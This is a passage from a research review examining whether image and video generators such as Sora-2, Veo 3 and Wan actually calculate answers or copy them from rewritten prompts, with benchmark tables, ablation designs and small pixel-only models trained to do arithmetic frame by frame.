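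Sora-2 scored 40.2%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (35.1%), GPT-5 (29.7%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (26.5%), which were leading language models in autumn 2025. But the clips were scored in three ways, and this was the highest of the three results. It came from a program that checked every fifth frame and took the most common option. Scoring only the last frame gave 33.4% and scoring the voice gave 28.0%, both below Claude's score. Using many frames makes sense because some clips end in colour bars or a black screen.

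Sora-2's lead also depends on two of the puzzles. On the three-lines puzzle, Sora-2 scored 88% by the many-frames method, and no language model scored more than 22%. In the other puzzle, a strip hides the middle of an arc, and the solver must pick which of five arcs on the far side continues it. Sora-2 scored 68%, and the language models scored between 12% and 20%. Without these two puzzles, Claude would lead by about 37% to 36%. Claude was also well ahead on puzzles about shapes, with 50.5% to Sora-2's 34.5%.

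Still, copying does not explain the two successes well. Tong and colleagues generated five clips for each arc puzzle and took the most common answer. The picture was right 90% of the time and the voice only 12%, the same mismatch as with the three lines. Sora-2 was told only to remove the strip, so it had to fill in the hidden part of the curve. Training on video gives it a lot of practice at continuing lines smoothly.

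The generator probably does this itself, although nobody outside OpenAI can switch off Sora-2's rewriter to confirm it. But the task is visual estimation, and a system can be good at that without being able to add 17 and 28.

### Previews of the finished clip

Researchers can look inside open models, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) did for several video models in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*. They argue that the reasoning happens mainly over the denoising steps, rather than from frame to frame as Wiedemer and colleagues had suggested. These models process all the frames together at every step, so the end of a clip can take shape at the same time as the beginning.

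A half-denoised latent looks mostly like noise when decoded. The researchers therefore decoded the generator's current prediction of the finished clip. In the notation used earlier for flow matching, this is

x̂ = z − σ v(z, σ, c)

which is where the clip would end up if the system removed all the remaining noise in one step. Computing x̂ at every step gives a series of previews.

In a maze, the early previews showed faint paths along several routes, and the later ones showed only one. In another task, a plant seemed to be moving toward four different shelves before it ended up on one. In a task about continuing a pattern of circles, a large circle and a small one overlapped at first. Wang and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and found several candidates, side by side or overlapping, in 72% of them. The rest were typically simpler tasks in which the previews showed a single solution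 from the start. The researchers compare the process to a search that follows many branches at once and prunes the bad ones.

At least part of this has a simpler explanation. At high noise, the generator's best prediction is close to an average of the clips that are still possible, and the preview x̂ shows that average. If two routes through the maze are still possible, both appear faintly. Any flow-matching model should produce such previews when more than one clip is still possible, whether or not it compares the routes.

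Wang and colleagues reply that the candidates are distinct and make sense for the task, unlike ordinary blur. They also found more of them in a model fine-tuned on reasoning puzzles than in general video models. This is fair evidence that the generator narrows the possibilities to sensible options, but it doesn't show how the generator chooses among them.

### Interfering with the generator

The researchers also intervened on their main model, VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of the open model Wan2.2 fine-tuned on videos of solved puzzles. It scores 0.685 on a benchmark of similar puzzles, compared with 0.371 for the original Wan2.2 and 0.974 for people.

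In one test, they replaced the whole latent with fresh noise at a single denoising step, and the score fell below 0.3. In another, they replaced one frame with noise at every step, and the score fell much less. The drop was largest around steps 20 to 30 of 50. They take this as evidence that the reasoning happens across the denoising steps rather than across the frames.

But the first treatment removes far more than the second. It erases everything the generator has produced so far and leaves fewer steps to start again, while the second leaves all the other frames intact, and the generator can use them to repair the missing one. A clip of a landscape, which involves no puzzle, would presumably be affected in much the same way. The test is therefore better evidence of when a clip's content becomes fixed than of how the generator solves anything.

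A more precise experiment intervened on individual layers of the generator. The researchers set up scenes with a blank background and two objects, such as a cat and a bicycle, one of which the model had to pick out. They ran two versions of each scene and recorded the output of each of the 40 layers. Then they repeated the first denoising step, replacing one layer's output with the output recorded from the other version. Swapping a single middle layer, roughly between the 15th and the 35th, could make the model pick the other object. Swaps in the early and final layers did this less often. The pattern held for ten pairs of objects and five random seeds.

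This shows that the choice depends on processing inside the generator. However, the model only had to find the object the prompt referred to, which is closer to understanding the question than to working out an answer.

Some evidence also suggests that a long search isn't essential. Wang and colleagues found that a version of the model compressed to four denoising steps still scored 0.605. Leaving the plan unfinished for longer may help, though. Qian, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning*, trained video generators on mazes, the Tower of Hanoi and four similar puzzles. A generator that finished each part of the clip before starting the next had an average success rate of 34.2%, while one that first drafted a rough, still noisy plan of the whole clip reached 60.3%.

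### Wrong answers seldom become right ones

If generators search and prune, right candidates should replace some wrong ones during denoising. Wang and colleagues describe such cases, including a set of rotated cubes that started with the wrong number of cubes and ended with the right number. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens by decoding intermediate steps from four open video models and labelling how the visible solution changed from one checkpoint to the next.

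| Steps compared | Unreadable | Unchanged | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 69.2% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 9.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 41.9% | 49.6% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| 3 and 4 | 22.2% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| 4 and 10 | 6.8% | 69.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 23.1% |
| 10 and 20 | 0.0% | 75.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.8% |
| 20 and 40 | 0.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |

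The percentages fit a sample of 117 cases, in which 0.9% would be one case. Between steps 10 and 20, about a quarter of the solutions changed from one wrong state to another, and none became right. If the generator were checking its candidates against the puzzle's rules, at least a few of these changes would probably have ended at the right answer.

The finding doesn't rule out computation in the first few steps, because a generator that went from an unreadable preview straight to the right answer would not count as having corrected itself. Open models also solve few of these tasks, so they have few chances to show a correction. Wan2.2 completed 2.3% of the benchmark's tasks without breaking a rule. The best commercial model, Seedance 2.0, completed 14.0%, while people solved 97.1%.

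Another result from He and colleagues gives this view some support. For some tasks, they wrote prompts that spelled out the whole solution. Some models improved, especially commercial ones, but the gains were limited, whereas fuller prompts had enormously improved the terminal model of Zhuge and colleagues. When a prompt states the answer to a sum, the model only has to draw it, but a generator given the solution to a sliding puzzle must still produce every legal move. So when a generator solves such a puzzle, it has probably done part of the computation itself, even if a rewriter helped.

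### Veo 3 beyond short, local tasks

In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how far such abilities extend in Veo 3. They chose 59 problems in 12 categories, including geometry, physics, counting and charts, and generated six clips per problem. Veo 3 did fairly well on short, local tasks, such as finding a large, distinct object, following a path with few branches or rotating a simple shape by a small angle.

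The model did much worse when it had to follow a rule over several steps. It took wrong turns in mazes with many branches and drew inconsistent arrows when the prompt gave rules for movement. When asked to connect points in a given order, it often drew a symmetrical or familiar shape instead. It tended to pick table entries at random. Guo and colleagues conclude that its behaviour follows surface patterns more than general principles.

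Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judge, gave Veo 3 an average of 1.45 out of 4. Sora-2 had the highest average of the six models tested, at 1.72. These averages are rough because they combine instruction-following with qualities such as smooth motion and a stable picture. Veo 3 averaged only 0.54 on instruction-following alone.

Veo 3 probably failed despite some help from Google's rewriter. These results are consistent with the maze and symmetry scores that Wiedemer and colleagues reported, since those tasks are visual and most of the mazes were small. Those scores give little reason to expect that the same generator can do sums.

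### Generators with no text at all

All the models discussed so far learned from pictures paired with text and use a text module to handle prompts. Chu and colleagues tested existing generators, which almost never answered unless text had supplied the answer. They also trained a family of small generators from scratch on pixels alone, with no paired text or text module.

Each problem appears on a square grey canvas, usually 192 pixels wide. The question is at the top in a fixed font, and two rows for the answer are at the bottom, below a horizontal line. The generator is a flow-matching transformer that works directly on the pixels, not on a compressed latent. It receives the current canvas and a noisy version of the next one, and it predicts the clean next canvas. It has no text encoder and never receives character codes. The smallest model has 7.6 million parameters (the numbers adjusted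 during training) and the largest has 458 million, far fewer than commercial generators have.

"Calculating or Copying" uses ten tasks. Four use only text: arithmetic expressions, multiplication, word problems and questions about invented people. The other six combine text with pictures, such as a maze in which the solver adds up the numbers along the route.

For each task used to compare ways of answering, they trained the same kind of model in two ways. A "direct" model goes from the question to the finished answer in one picture. A "frame-by-frame" model learns from worked solutions, one step at a time, and at test time each canvas it draws becomes the input for the next. The canvas is its only memory, so any intermediate result it needs later must be visible there.

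This is the clearest positive case of native computation so far, because the usual other sources of an answer are missing: there is no prompt for a rewriter to expand, no text module that could solve the problem, and no tool. The model is conditioned at first only on the pixels of the question, and later also on what it has drawn itself. A program reads the result by matching each character with the font, so the marking doesn't involve a language model either.

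Simple recall can't easily explain the results. The researchers generated training problems at random and tested the model on held-out ones. The word problems used names the model had never seen, and some of the test expressions had eight operations, twice the maximum in training. The model may well have memorised single steps such as 7 − 2, but it had to combine them in new ways.

### One problem, frame by frame

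One mixed task shows how the canvas serves as working memory. The question, "paint where dots = 7-2", appears above three irregular grey regions labelled A, B and C. Suppose they contain five, one and three dots respectively.

In the first frame, the model writes "7-2=5" on a row reserved for notes. In each of the next nine frames, it circles one more dot and updates a running count, which starts at "A1" and ends at "A5 B1 C3". It then compares each count with the 5 in its notes, one region per frame, and adds a plus sign to A and minus signs to B and C. Finally, it copies the letter A into the answer box, draws a box around the label A and paints that region. The solution takes about 16 frames.

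An answer counts as correct only if the letter and the notes are right and the paint closely matches the region. The model with 130 million parameters solved 98.1% of new problems. The direct model, which only had to get the letter and the painting right, solved 29.2%. Guessing among the three regions would give about 33%, so the direct model had apparently learned to paint a region but not to find the right one.

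### What the written steps add

The gap was just as clear on the text-only tasks. All the scores below are for models with 130 million parameters after 40,000 training steps.

| Task | Frame by frame | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 78.6% | 1.2% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 88.3% | 33.2% |
| Calculate, then paint a region | 98.1% | 29.2% |
| Trace two curves, then add their values | 49.2% | 17.0% |

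The word problems have three steps. A person starts with some number of objects, and each sentence adds to that number, subtracts from it, multiplies it or halves it. If the frame-by-frame model had memorised whole problems, the direct model should have been able to do the same, since it trained on the same data.

Training the direct models for four times as many steps didn't help much, and they reached only 31.1% on the painting task and 17.2% on the curves. The comparison isn't entirely equal, though, because the frame-by-frame model reruns the whole denoising process for every frame and so uses several times as much computation per problem. It also learns from worked solutions, while the direct model gets only the final canvas.

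The model scored 33.2% on expressions, far more than it would by guessing numbers, and it drew each answer in a single picture with no written steps. So a generator can do some arithmetic within one round of denoising. However, the test expressions range from one operation to eight, and the short ones may account for much of that score.

These results also help explain why the terminal model learned so little arithmetic from about 50,000 recordings. The pixel models went through 5 to 10 million training examples in 40,000 steps, and their direct answers to word problems were still only 1.2% correct. For the mixed tasks, Chu and colleagues usually also gave the pixels that change in a step 31 times more weight than the rest. This increases the effect of a wrong digit on the training error, which would otherwise be very small.

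### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Frame-by-frame accuracy on word problems rose from 3.7% with 7.6 million parameters to 47.8% with 33 million and 78.6% with 130 million. Chu and colleagues liken this to abilities that seem to emerge suddenly as language models grow. Much of the jump may come from small improvements at each step that multiply together. If a solution has three equally difficult steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong, these scores correspond to success rates of about 33%, 78% and 92% per step (for example, 0.92³ is about 0.78).

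The researchers measured the error per step more directly on a mixture of expressions, multiplication and factual questions. They gave the model a correct canvas and checked whether the next frame contained a wrong character. The error L fell with the number of parameters N according to a power law:

L = 49.6 × N^(−0.360)

Each doubling of the model's size removes about 22% of the errors. The researchers fitted this line to models of up to 130 million parameters, and it predicted an error of 3.81% for the largest model, close to the measured 3.74%. The match was partly luck, since variation between training runs could have made the prediction miss by more than 20% in either direction. Still, the trend held over a sixtyfold range of sizes.

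Reinforcement learning provides the best evidence that the models can do more than imitate worked solutions. The model attempted each problem eight times, and a program read the answers from the pixels. Training then made the steps of the better attempts more likely. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model received no worked solutions at this stage. Accuracy on word problems rose from 23.7% to 84.6%, while further training on worked solutions with comparable compute reached at most 39.0%.

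This gain looks larger than it is because the model started at only 23.7%. It had learned from solutions that carried out one to three operations per frame, which is harder than one at a time. Reinforcement learning brought it only six points above the model that scored 78.6%. On arithmetic expressions, its average solution grew from 3.36 frames to 4.01, so the model had learned to take smaller steps through its own attempts.

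Zhuge and colleagues suggested that reinforcement learning might explain Sora 2's high score in the terminal test. The pixel models show that reinforcement learning can improve arithmetic in a generator that can already do some, but they don't show whether OpenAI trained Sora 2 this way.

### From small canvases to general-purpose generators

Chu and colleagues conclude that existing generators fail because of how developers train them, not because they work in pixels. The claim about pixels is well supported, since one working example is enough to show that pixels can carry a calculation. The claim about training is plausible but less certain, because the models in the study also differ from commercial generators in architecture and size, and the study doesn't separate these factors.

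The models also have very little else to learn. Every canvas uses one font on a fixed grid, and the problems follow a few templates. Most of the models specialise in a single task. Before any reinforcement learning, the models had learned from worked solutions which steps to take and where to write the results. The study does not show that a generator would discover long calculations from ordinary pictures, or that one trained on these canvases could read a sum in a photograph.

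Results from a larger generator suggest that the benefits of such training carry over only partly to other kinds of task. A study by He and colleagues compared VBVR-Wan2.2, the puzzle-trained model that Wang and colleagues had studied, with the original Wan2.2. On a 100-point scale, the puzzle-trained model's average score was 40.5 points higher on tasks with the same structure as the training puzzles, 17.1 points higher on tasks with a partly similar structure, and only 6.2 points higher on tasks with a different structure.

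## Does success survive when the answer is taken out of the prompt?

Unlike the small generators that learned from pixels alone, ordinary generators have text that can give them the answer. To test what they can work out, a tester has to remove the answer from that text and run them again. Researchers have done this either by switching off the prompt rewriter or by deleting only the answer from the rewritten prompt. Both methods have brought scores on sums and factual questions down to zero or very close to it, though both have problems.

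### Removing the answer and nothing else

Suppose a system has correctly filled in a card that reads "17 + 28 = ?". The tester first saves the prompt that the generator received. A rewriter may have expanded this prompt into a description of the card and an instruction to write 45 in the box.

Next, the tester searches this prompt for the answer in every form it could take. Besides the digits, the prompt might contain "forty-five", "a 4 followed by a 5", or a later remark that the 4 and the 5 should be equally tall. Chu and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.8-Max, for this step. It removed answers spelled out letter by letter, variants with accents, and fragments such as the ", D.C." left over from "Washington, D.C."

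The rest of the prompt stays the same, including the description of the card and the instruction to write in the box. The tester then runs the generator again with the same random seed, so both runs start from the same noise. The generator has answer-free conditioning if no trace of the answer remains in the text, the picture or anything else it receives.

### Three scores

An answer-free score is hard to interpret by itself, because a generator can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with arithmetic. It helps to have three scores for the same items:

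- The answer-free score, F, is the share of correct results when the conditioning contains no answer.
- The normal score, N, is the share when the system runs as usual.
- The answer-given score, G, is the share when the prompt states the correct answer to every item.

The gap between N and F measures how much the system's success depends on having the answer in the conditioning. If G is well above N, the generator could have drawn more correct answers than the rewriter gave it. If G is low, the generator can't draw answers reliably, so a low F isn't evidence that it can't calculate.

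The three scores also give a rough estimate of how often the normal conditioning contains the correct answer. If that share is s, then

N = sG + (1 − s)F

and so

s = (N − F) / (G − F)

This assumes that the generator draws a stated answer equally well whoever wrote the prompt.

*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to these three scores for BAGEL, the open unified model that drew five apples when asked for four. Its prompts never state what the picture should contain. An arithmetic prompt, for example, tells a short story in which objects come and go, and the model has to draw the number left at the end. BAGEL got 6.6% of the pictures right from the original prompts. When it first reasoned in text and then drew from only the refined prompt at the end of that reasoning, it got 62.6% right. It got 69.6% right with prompts that another language model wrote from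 the correct answers and people checked.

Putting these numbers into the formula gives an s of about 0.89. In a separate check, a language model judged 93.4% of BAGEL's written reasoning to be correct, which is close to this estimate. The match is only approximate because the original prompts lack the refined wording as well as the answer.

G is easiest to measure when the whole answer fits in a few characters, as it does for a sum. He and colleagues also gave video models the full solutions to visual puzzles, but they note that some of those solutions are hard to describe precisely in words.

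### Wan 2.5 with its rewriter switched off

Tong and colleagues suspected that a rewriter was doing Sora-2's mathematics, but OpenAI doesn't let users turn it off. They therefore tested Wan 2.5, an Alibaba video model whose rewriter can be turned off. They used questions from GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and MMMU (college-level questions with pictures). As with Sora-2, they marked the last frame and the spoken answer separately.

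| Test | Last frame, rewriter off | Last frame, rewriter on | Spoken answer, rewriter off | Spoken answer, rewriter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 78.4% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| MMLU | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| MMMU | 2.0% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% |

One word problem shows what the rewriter contributed. There are 6 girls in a park and "twice the number of boys", and the question is how many children there are. The user's prompt contains this problem and an instruction to solve it step by step on a whiteboard. In the rewritten prompt, a hand writes "Girls = 6", then "Boys = 2 × 6 = 12", then "Total kids = 6 + 12 = 18", and a voice states that the answer is 18. The generator only had to reproduce these lines and the stated answer. The rewriter had also resolved an ambiguity, since the problem could mean that there are twice as many girls as boys.

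With the rewriter off, the clip repeated the problem and ended with "The answer is ... (final answer)". Those words come from the instruction, where they mark the place for the answer. The generator again copied text from its prompt, but this time the text contained no solution.

With the rewriter on, Wan 2.5 was more often right on screen than in speech, the reverse of Sora-2. In the park example, the rewritten prompt stated the answer for both speech and screen. If that was typical, the gap mostly reflects how well Wan 2.5 writes and speaks what it is given, rather than how well it solves problems.

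The MMLU result is a reason for caution. The questions have four options, so random guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. Wan 2.5 scored zero with its rewriter off, which suggests that it usually failed to show any readable choice. Switching off the rewriter therefore removed more than the answers, perhaps including the instructions that got the generator to produce an answer at all.

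### Printed cards with and without a rewriter

Chu and colleagues separated these effects better by adding a condition in which only the answer disappears. Their benchmark consists of the printed cards described at the start, each with the same fixed instruction, and covers six tasks:

- Copy: copy a random string of characters.
- Instruction: apply a rule to a word, such as writing it backwards.
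- Context: find a word in a short passage.
- Visual: answer a question about a scene of coloured shapes.
- Arithmetic: work out a short expression.
- Factual: answer a question such as the capital of a country.

In the Default condition, the generator receives the card and the fixed instruction. In the Rewrite condition, a rewriter that can take the card as input first expands the instruction into a detailed prompt, which often contains the answer. The Delete condition uses the rewritten prompt with the answer removed. Default and Delete are both meant to measure what the generator does without the answer, using a short prompt in Default and a long one in Delete.

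Qwen3.8-Max also did the marking. It transcribed whatever was in the answer box without access to the question or the correct answer, and an item counted only if the transcription matched the correct answer exactly. Withholding the question and answer matters because the same model deleted the answers and ran some of the rewriters. With access to the correct answer, it might have misread a smudge as the expected digit.

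| Model | Default | Rewrite | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (images) | 0.0% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| FLUX.3-klein (images) | 0.0% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| FLUX.2-klein (images) | 0.0% | 55.5% | 0.0% |
| LongCat-Image-Edit (images) | 0.0% | 20.4% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0.0% |
| OmniWeaving (video) | 0.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosmos3 (video) | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

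The best evidence comes from MiniMax-H3, Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX.3-klein, which drew most answers correctly with the full rewritten prompt and none after the answer was deleted. Wan2.2's zero in the Delete condition adds little, because it almost never showed the right answer even with the full prompt. OmniWeaving received the same rewritten prompts and got 24.0% right, so the two models differ in how well they use the text.

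For the video models, the Delete score covers only Arithmetic and Factual items, while the other two scores cover all six tasks. The restriction makes sense because a Copy card has the answer printed in the question, so the model's input still contains the answer after it is deleted from the prompt. The four open image editors also scored zero on Arithmetic and Factual after deletion. With the full rewrite, Qwen-Image-2.1 had solved 92% of the Arithmetic items and FLUX.3-klein 78%.

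Another pattern in the Rewrite scores suggests that the generators copy answers from the prompt. If they were doing the tasks themselves, copying a string should be the easiest of the six. Yet with its rewriter, Qwen-Image-2.1 got only 43% of the Copy items right, compared with 95% of a set of rephrased factual questions. Copy was also the lowest score for four of the other five image editors that scored zero without a rewriter. We would expect this if the generators write out whatever the prompt states, because "Madrid" is much easier to write than a random string. The rewriters may also have misread some of the strings.

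All the generators in the table except MiniMax-H3 scored zero in the Default condition, even on plain copying, so the zeros alone don't show that calculation is the step that fails.

### One switch on Alibaba's hosted models

Chu and colleagues also tested three models through Alibaba's interface, where they could turn each model's built-in rewriter on and off. They kept the card, instruction, random seed and model the same in both runs. Repeated runs with the same settings gave almost identical pictures, so chance can't explain the difference between the two runs.

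| Model | Rewriter off | Rewriter on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro (images) | 0.0% | 91.7% |
| Wan2.6-Image (images) | 0.0% | 81.7% |
| Wan 3.0 (video, last frame) | 0.0% | 83.3% |

With the rewriter off, the two image models left every answer box empty. Wan 3.0 either left the box empty or scribbled something in it, such as "#ab)".

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 cards, ten for each task. With zero correct out of 60, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, which is small compared with a rise of more than 80 points. A generator that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 60 cards about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05).

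These results are useful because they concern products people can buy, with the rewriters the company chose. But Alibaba doesn't let users edit the rewritten prompt before it reaches the generator, so the researchers couldn't delete only the answer. For GPT-Image-2.5, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Nano-Banana-2.1, they couldn't even switch off the language model. These three systems scored between 92.0% and 98.0%, but nobody outside the companies knows how they would score without the answer in the prompt. Chu and colleagues infer, but did not test, that these systems also depend on text reasoning. The inference is plausible given what OpenAI and Google say about their systems.

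### Answers that the encoder may still pass on

Even when the prompt no longer contains the answer, the text encoder may work it out from the card and pass it on. When Chu and colleagues used Qwen-Image-2.1's encoder as a chatbot, it answered most of the benchmark's factual and arithmetic questions correctly.

To find out whether the answer reaches the generator, researchers ran the vectors that the encoder passes on through the encoder's own final layer, which normally predicts the next word. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the first token of the correct answer was among the ten most likely, but the generator wrote none of these answers.

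So the generator's conditioning may never have been completely free of the answer. If the generator had succeeded, this would be a serious problem, because the success could have come from the encoder. But it failed even with this possible help, which makes the result, if anything, more striking. The generator seems to need the answer in a form it has learned to draw, not just as a faint trace in the encoder's output. Chu and colleagues report this check only for factual questions, so it's unclear whether the encoder's output contains similar traces of sums.

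### Benchmarks where a rewriter spells out what the prompt implies

*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of rewriting prompts that are less like exam questions. Its 900 prompts leave something important unsaid. One group contains idioms, such as telling a joke "to break the ice". A second asks for something without naming it, such as the team that won the 2022 World Cup. A third asks for scenes that obey a law of physics, and a fourth for designs with a lot of text, such as an infographic about online risks for children.

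The researchers ran 16 image models on the original prompts and on versions in which GPT-4o had worked out what each prompt implied and described it explicitly. A language model scored the pictures out of 100, giving most weight to whether they showed the implied content. The explicit prompts raised the overall scores of the 13 open models by between 12.0 and 25.5 points but hardly changed those of the three commercial models.

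| Model | Idioms | Text-heavy designs | People, places and things | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | +34.9 | +6.8 | +32.0 | +14.9 |
| Qwen-Image | +22.0 | +5.0 | +22.4 | +12.4 |
| Nano Banana | −2.2 | −1.3 | +2.9 | −0.8 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck for the open models, and the differences between the columns partly support this. An infographic has no single hidden fact for the rewriter to reveal, so the gains in that column roughly show how much a fuller description helps by itself. They are much smaller than the gains on idioms. However, the two open models also started with higher scores on designs, so they had less room to improve.

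Nano Banana writes out its reasoning before it draws, which is probably why a second language model added little. Its unchanged score therefore doesn't show that its generator can do without such help.

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, made a similar comparison for image-editing tasks that require academic knowledge. For example, a model might have to edit a picture of a molecule to show the product of a reaction, without being told how the structure changes. For 68 tasks, the researchers also wrote instructions that spell out the edit. An edit counted as accurate only if it got full marks for its subject matter, for leaving the rest of the picture as it should be, and for readability.

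With the explicit instructions, the score of Nano Banana 2, a newer Google model, rose from 35.3% to 65.7%. The score of the open model Qwen-Edit-2511 rose from 1.5% to 8.8%, or from one correct edit to six. Even with a language model built in, Nano Banana 2 evidently hadn't worked out everything in the explicit instructions on its own. Qwen-Edit-2511 still did poorly because, even when told how a molecule changes, it had to draw the result correctly. The answers to Chu and colleagues' symbolic probes are easier to draw, since they are only a few characters long.

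Neither T2I-ReasonBench nor GRADE includes a deletion condition. The explicit prompts both add the missing content and make the request clearer, and the scores don't separate these two effects. In GRADE, Nano Banana 2 also improved from 83.8 to 93.0 on visual consistency, which measures things like leaving unrelated parts of the picture alone. That doesn't require knowledge of chemistry, so some of its improvement probably came from clearer instructions.

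### Why the off switch is the weaker test

Both studies illustrate the problem with simply switching a rewriter off. This removes the answer, but also the layout, the typeface, the restated question and everything else the rewriter added. It leaves the generator with a short prompt of a kind that was rare in its training. A drop in the score could come from any of these changes.

Sometimes the other changes do harm, and the score rises when the rewriter is off. On Geirhos and colleagues' ball-and-buckets task, a Wan video model picked the right bucket in 37.7% of cases with the rewriter on and 42.3% with it off. The difference is small, but it shows that a rewriter doesn't automatically help. The rewriter may have described the scene less accurately than the picture shows it, or given the generator a wrong prediction to draw.

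A rewriter told not to solve anything can still give away the answer. *Sci-VBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific videos, used Gemini 3 Flash to restate prompts in more concrete visual terms without changing the scenario. Scores for scientific correctness rose by 23.3% for one open video model and by 51.7% for another, more than the scores for following the prompt or for visual consistency. The clearer wording may have helped the generators use what they had already learned. But it's hard to describe an experiment in concrete visual terms without revealing the outcome, so some of the rewrites may have included it.

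Deleting only the answer avoids most of this, because the two prompts then differ by a few words. If the score collapses, those words must have something to do with it.

### How a deletion can mislead

Removing only the answer can leave too much of the solution in the prompt. In the park example, removing every mention of the total still leaves "6 + 12 =" on the whiteboard, so the generator only has to do a simple addition and doesn't have to understand the problem. If the prompt also says that the answer has two digits and ends in 8, even the addition becomes mostly unnecessary. A tester who removes the final answer should therefore also remove the working that leads to it, or at least report results with and without the working separately.

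Leftover text of this kind should usually raise the score on prompts with the answer removed. It can't explain the scores of zero that Chu and colleagues found, since a generator that failed with this help would presumably also have failed without it.

The more serious objection to their result is that deleting the answer can also damage the prompt. Suppose the rewritten prompt contained an instruction to write "45" in the box. Deleting the answer leaves an instruction to write "" in the box, and a generator that follows it faithfully will leave the box empty. When a rewritten prompt consisted of nothing but the answer, Chu and colleagues replaced it with the neutral phrase "the answer". That avoids an empty prompt, but a generator might write those two words, much as Wan 2.5 copied its placeholder.

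Generators can be quite sensitive to the text around the part of the prompt they need. Yang and colleagues found that BAGEL scored 62.6% when it drew from the refined prompt alone, but only 17.8% when the input also included the original prompt and BAGEL's full reasoning. Repeating the refined prompt eight times lowered the score only to 56.6%, so length was not the main reason for the drop. Leftover reasoning may interfere with generation as well as help it.

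The Default condition partly answers the objection. Its prompt is short but has no gap, and the open image editors scored zero there too. The prompt with the answer deleted is detailed but possibly damaged, so it would take two separate problems to produce the same result. I find this fairly convincing, but the evidence would be stronger if the answer were deleted more cleanly.

*When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) deleted one difficult requirement from each prompt, leaving a natural request. For example, a prompt in which a wave flattens a sandcastle became a prompt for a sandcastle on a beach. The clips from the shortened prompts looked like the failed clips from the full ones, as if the generator had ignored the difficult part.

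A tester could replace the answer to a sum with a description that still has to be worked out, changing "write 45 in the box" to "write the sum of 17 and 28 in the box". The new prompt is complete and asks for the right thing without containing the answer, so if generators still failed with prompts like this, damage to the prompt would no longer be a good explanation. A tester could also delete another detail of similar length, such as the colour of the digits, to check that deletion itself doesn't ruin the picture.

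### Putting a wrong answer in the prompt

The reverse test replaces the correct answer in the prompt with a wrong one. The tester keeps the card that reads "17 + 28 = ?", changes "write 45 in the box" to "write 46 in the box", and checks which number the generator draws. No study that did this with an image or video generator has turned up so far.

The closest published experiment, in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), tested CapImagine, a model that answers questions about pictures in words. CapImagine first writes a description of what it imagines and then gives its answer. The researchers removed the answer, had another language model alter the description so that it led to a wrong conclusion, and gave the altered text back to CapImagine to finish. Its final answers changed markedly, so it was relying on the text. The experiment does not show whether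 a generator would do the same when the question is printed in front of it.

If the generator draws 45 despite the false instruction, the number must have come from somewhere other than the prompt's wording. The generator may have calculated or remembered it, or the text encoder may have passed it on. A single 45 could be an accident, but if a generator regularly corrected false prompts, that would be strong evidence that generators don't only draw what the prompt specifies.

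Drawing 46 would show that the generator follows the prompt when the prompt and the card disagree, but not that it is unable to add. People who can add will also write 46 if told to. For example, in one task, the pixel-only models of Chu and colleagues count the dots in three regions, write the letter of the region with the most, and paint that region. During training, the researchers sometimes replaced the letter with a random one and made the matching region the correct one to paint. A model trained this way should paint the wrong region when given the wrong letter, even though it can count the dots and find the right letter by itself.

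The wrong-answer test therefore works best alongside the answer-free one. Suppose the correct answer is 45, and a generator draws 46 when the prompt gives 46. If it draws nothing useful when the prompt leaves the answer out, it is probably copying. If it draws 45, it can find the answer but follows the prompt when the two conflict.

The tester would have to send the false prompt straight to the generator, because a rewriter given the card might correct 46 to 45, making it look as if the generator had done the sum. Trying several wrong answers for each card would also help, since a badly drawn 45 can look like 46 but is very unlikely to look like 71.

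## Is the failure in calculating, or in reading and writing?

An empty answer box is weak evidence that a generator can't do arithmetic, because it may have failed to read the question or write the result. This makes the zero scores that Chu and colleagues found on sums hard to interpret, since most of the models they tested without a rewriter couldn't even copy a visible string.

### The floor effect

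When a test is too hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure, everyone scores near the bottom, so the scores don't show who has the ability. Testers call this a floor effect.

Suppose a generator reads a card correctly with probability r, calculates correctly with probability c, and writes the result correctly with probability w. It then solves a share r × c × w of the sums, but copies a share r × w of the strings, because copying needs no calculation. Dividing one by the other gives

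c = (score on sums) / (score on copying)

For Qwen-Image-2.1 or FLUX.3-klein without a rewriter, this is 0/0, which fits any value of c.

The estimate is more useful for SenseNova, a unified model in the same study. With its written reasoning switched off, it copied 87% of the strings but solved only 2% of the sums, which makes c about 2%. It also wrote 99.7% of the answers correctly when the prompt stated them. So SenseNova seems to fail at calculating, at least when it can't reason in text first. The estimate is rough because it assumes reading and writing are equally hard on both kinds of card.

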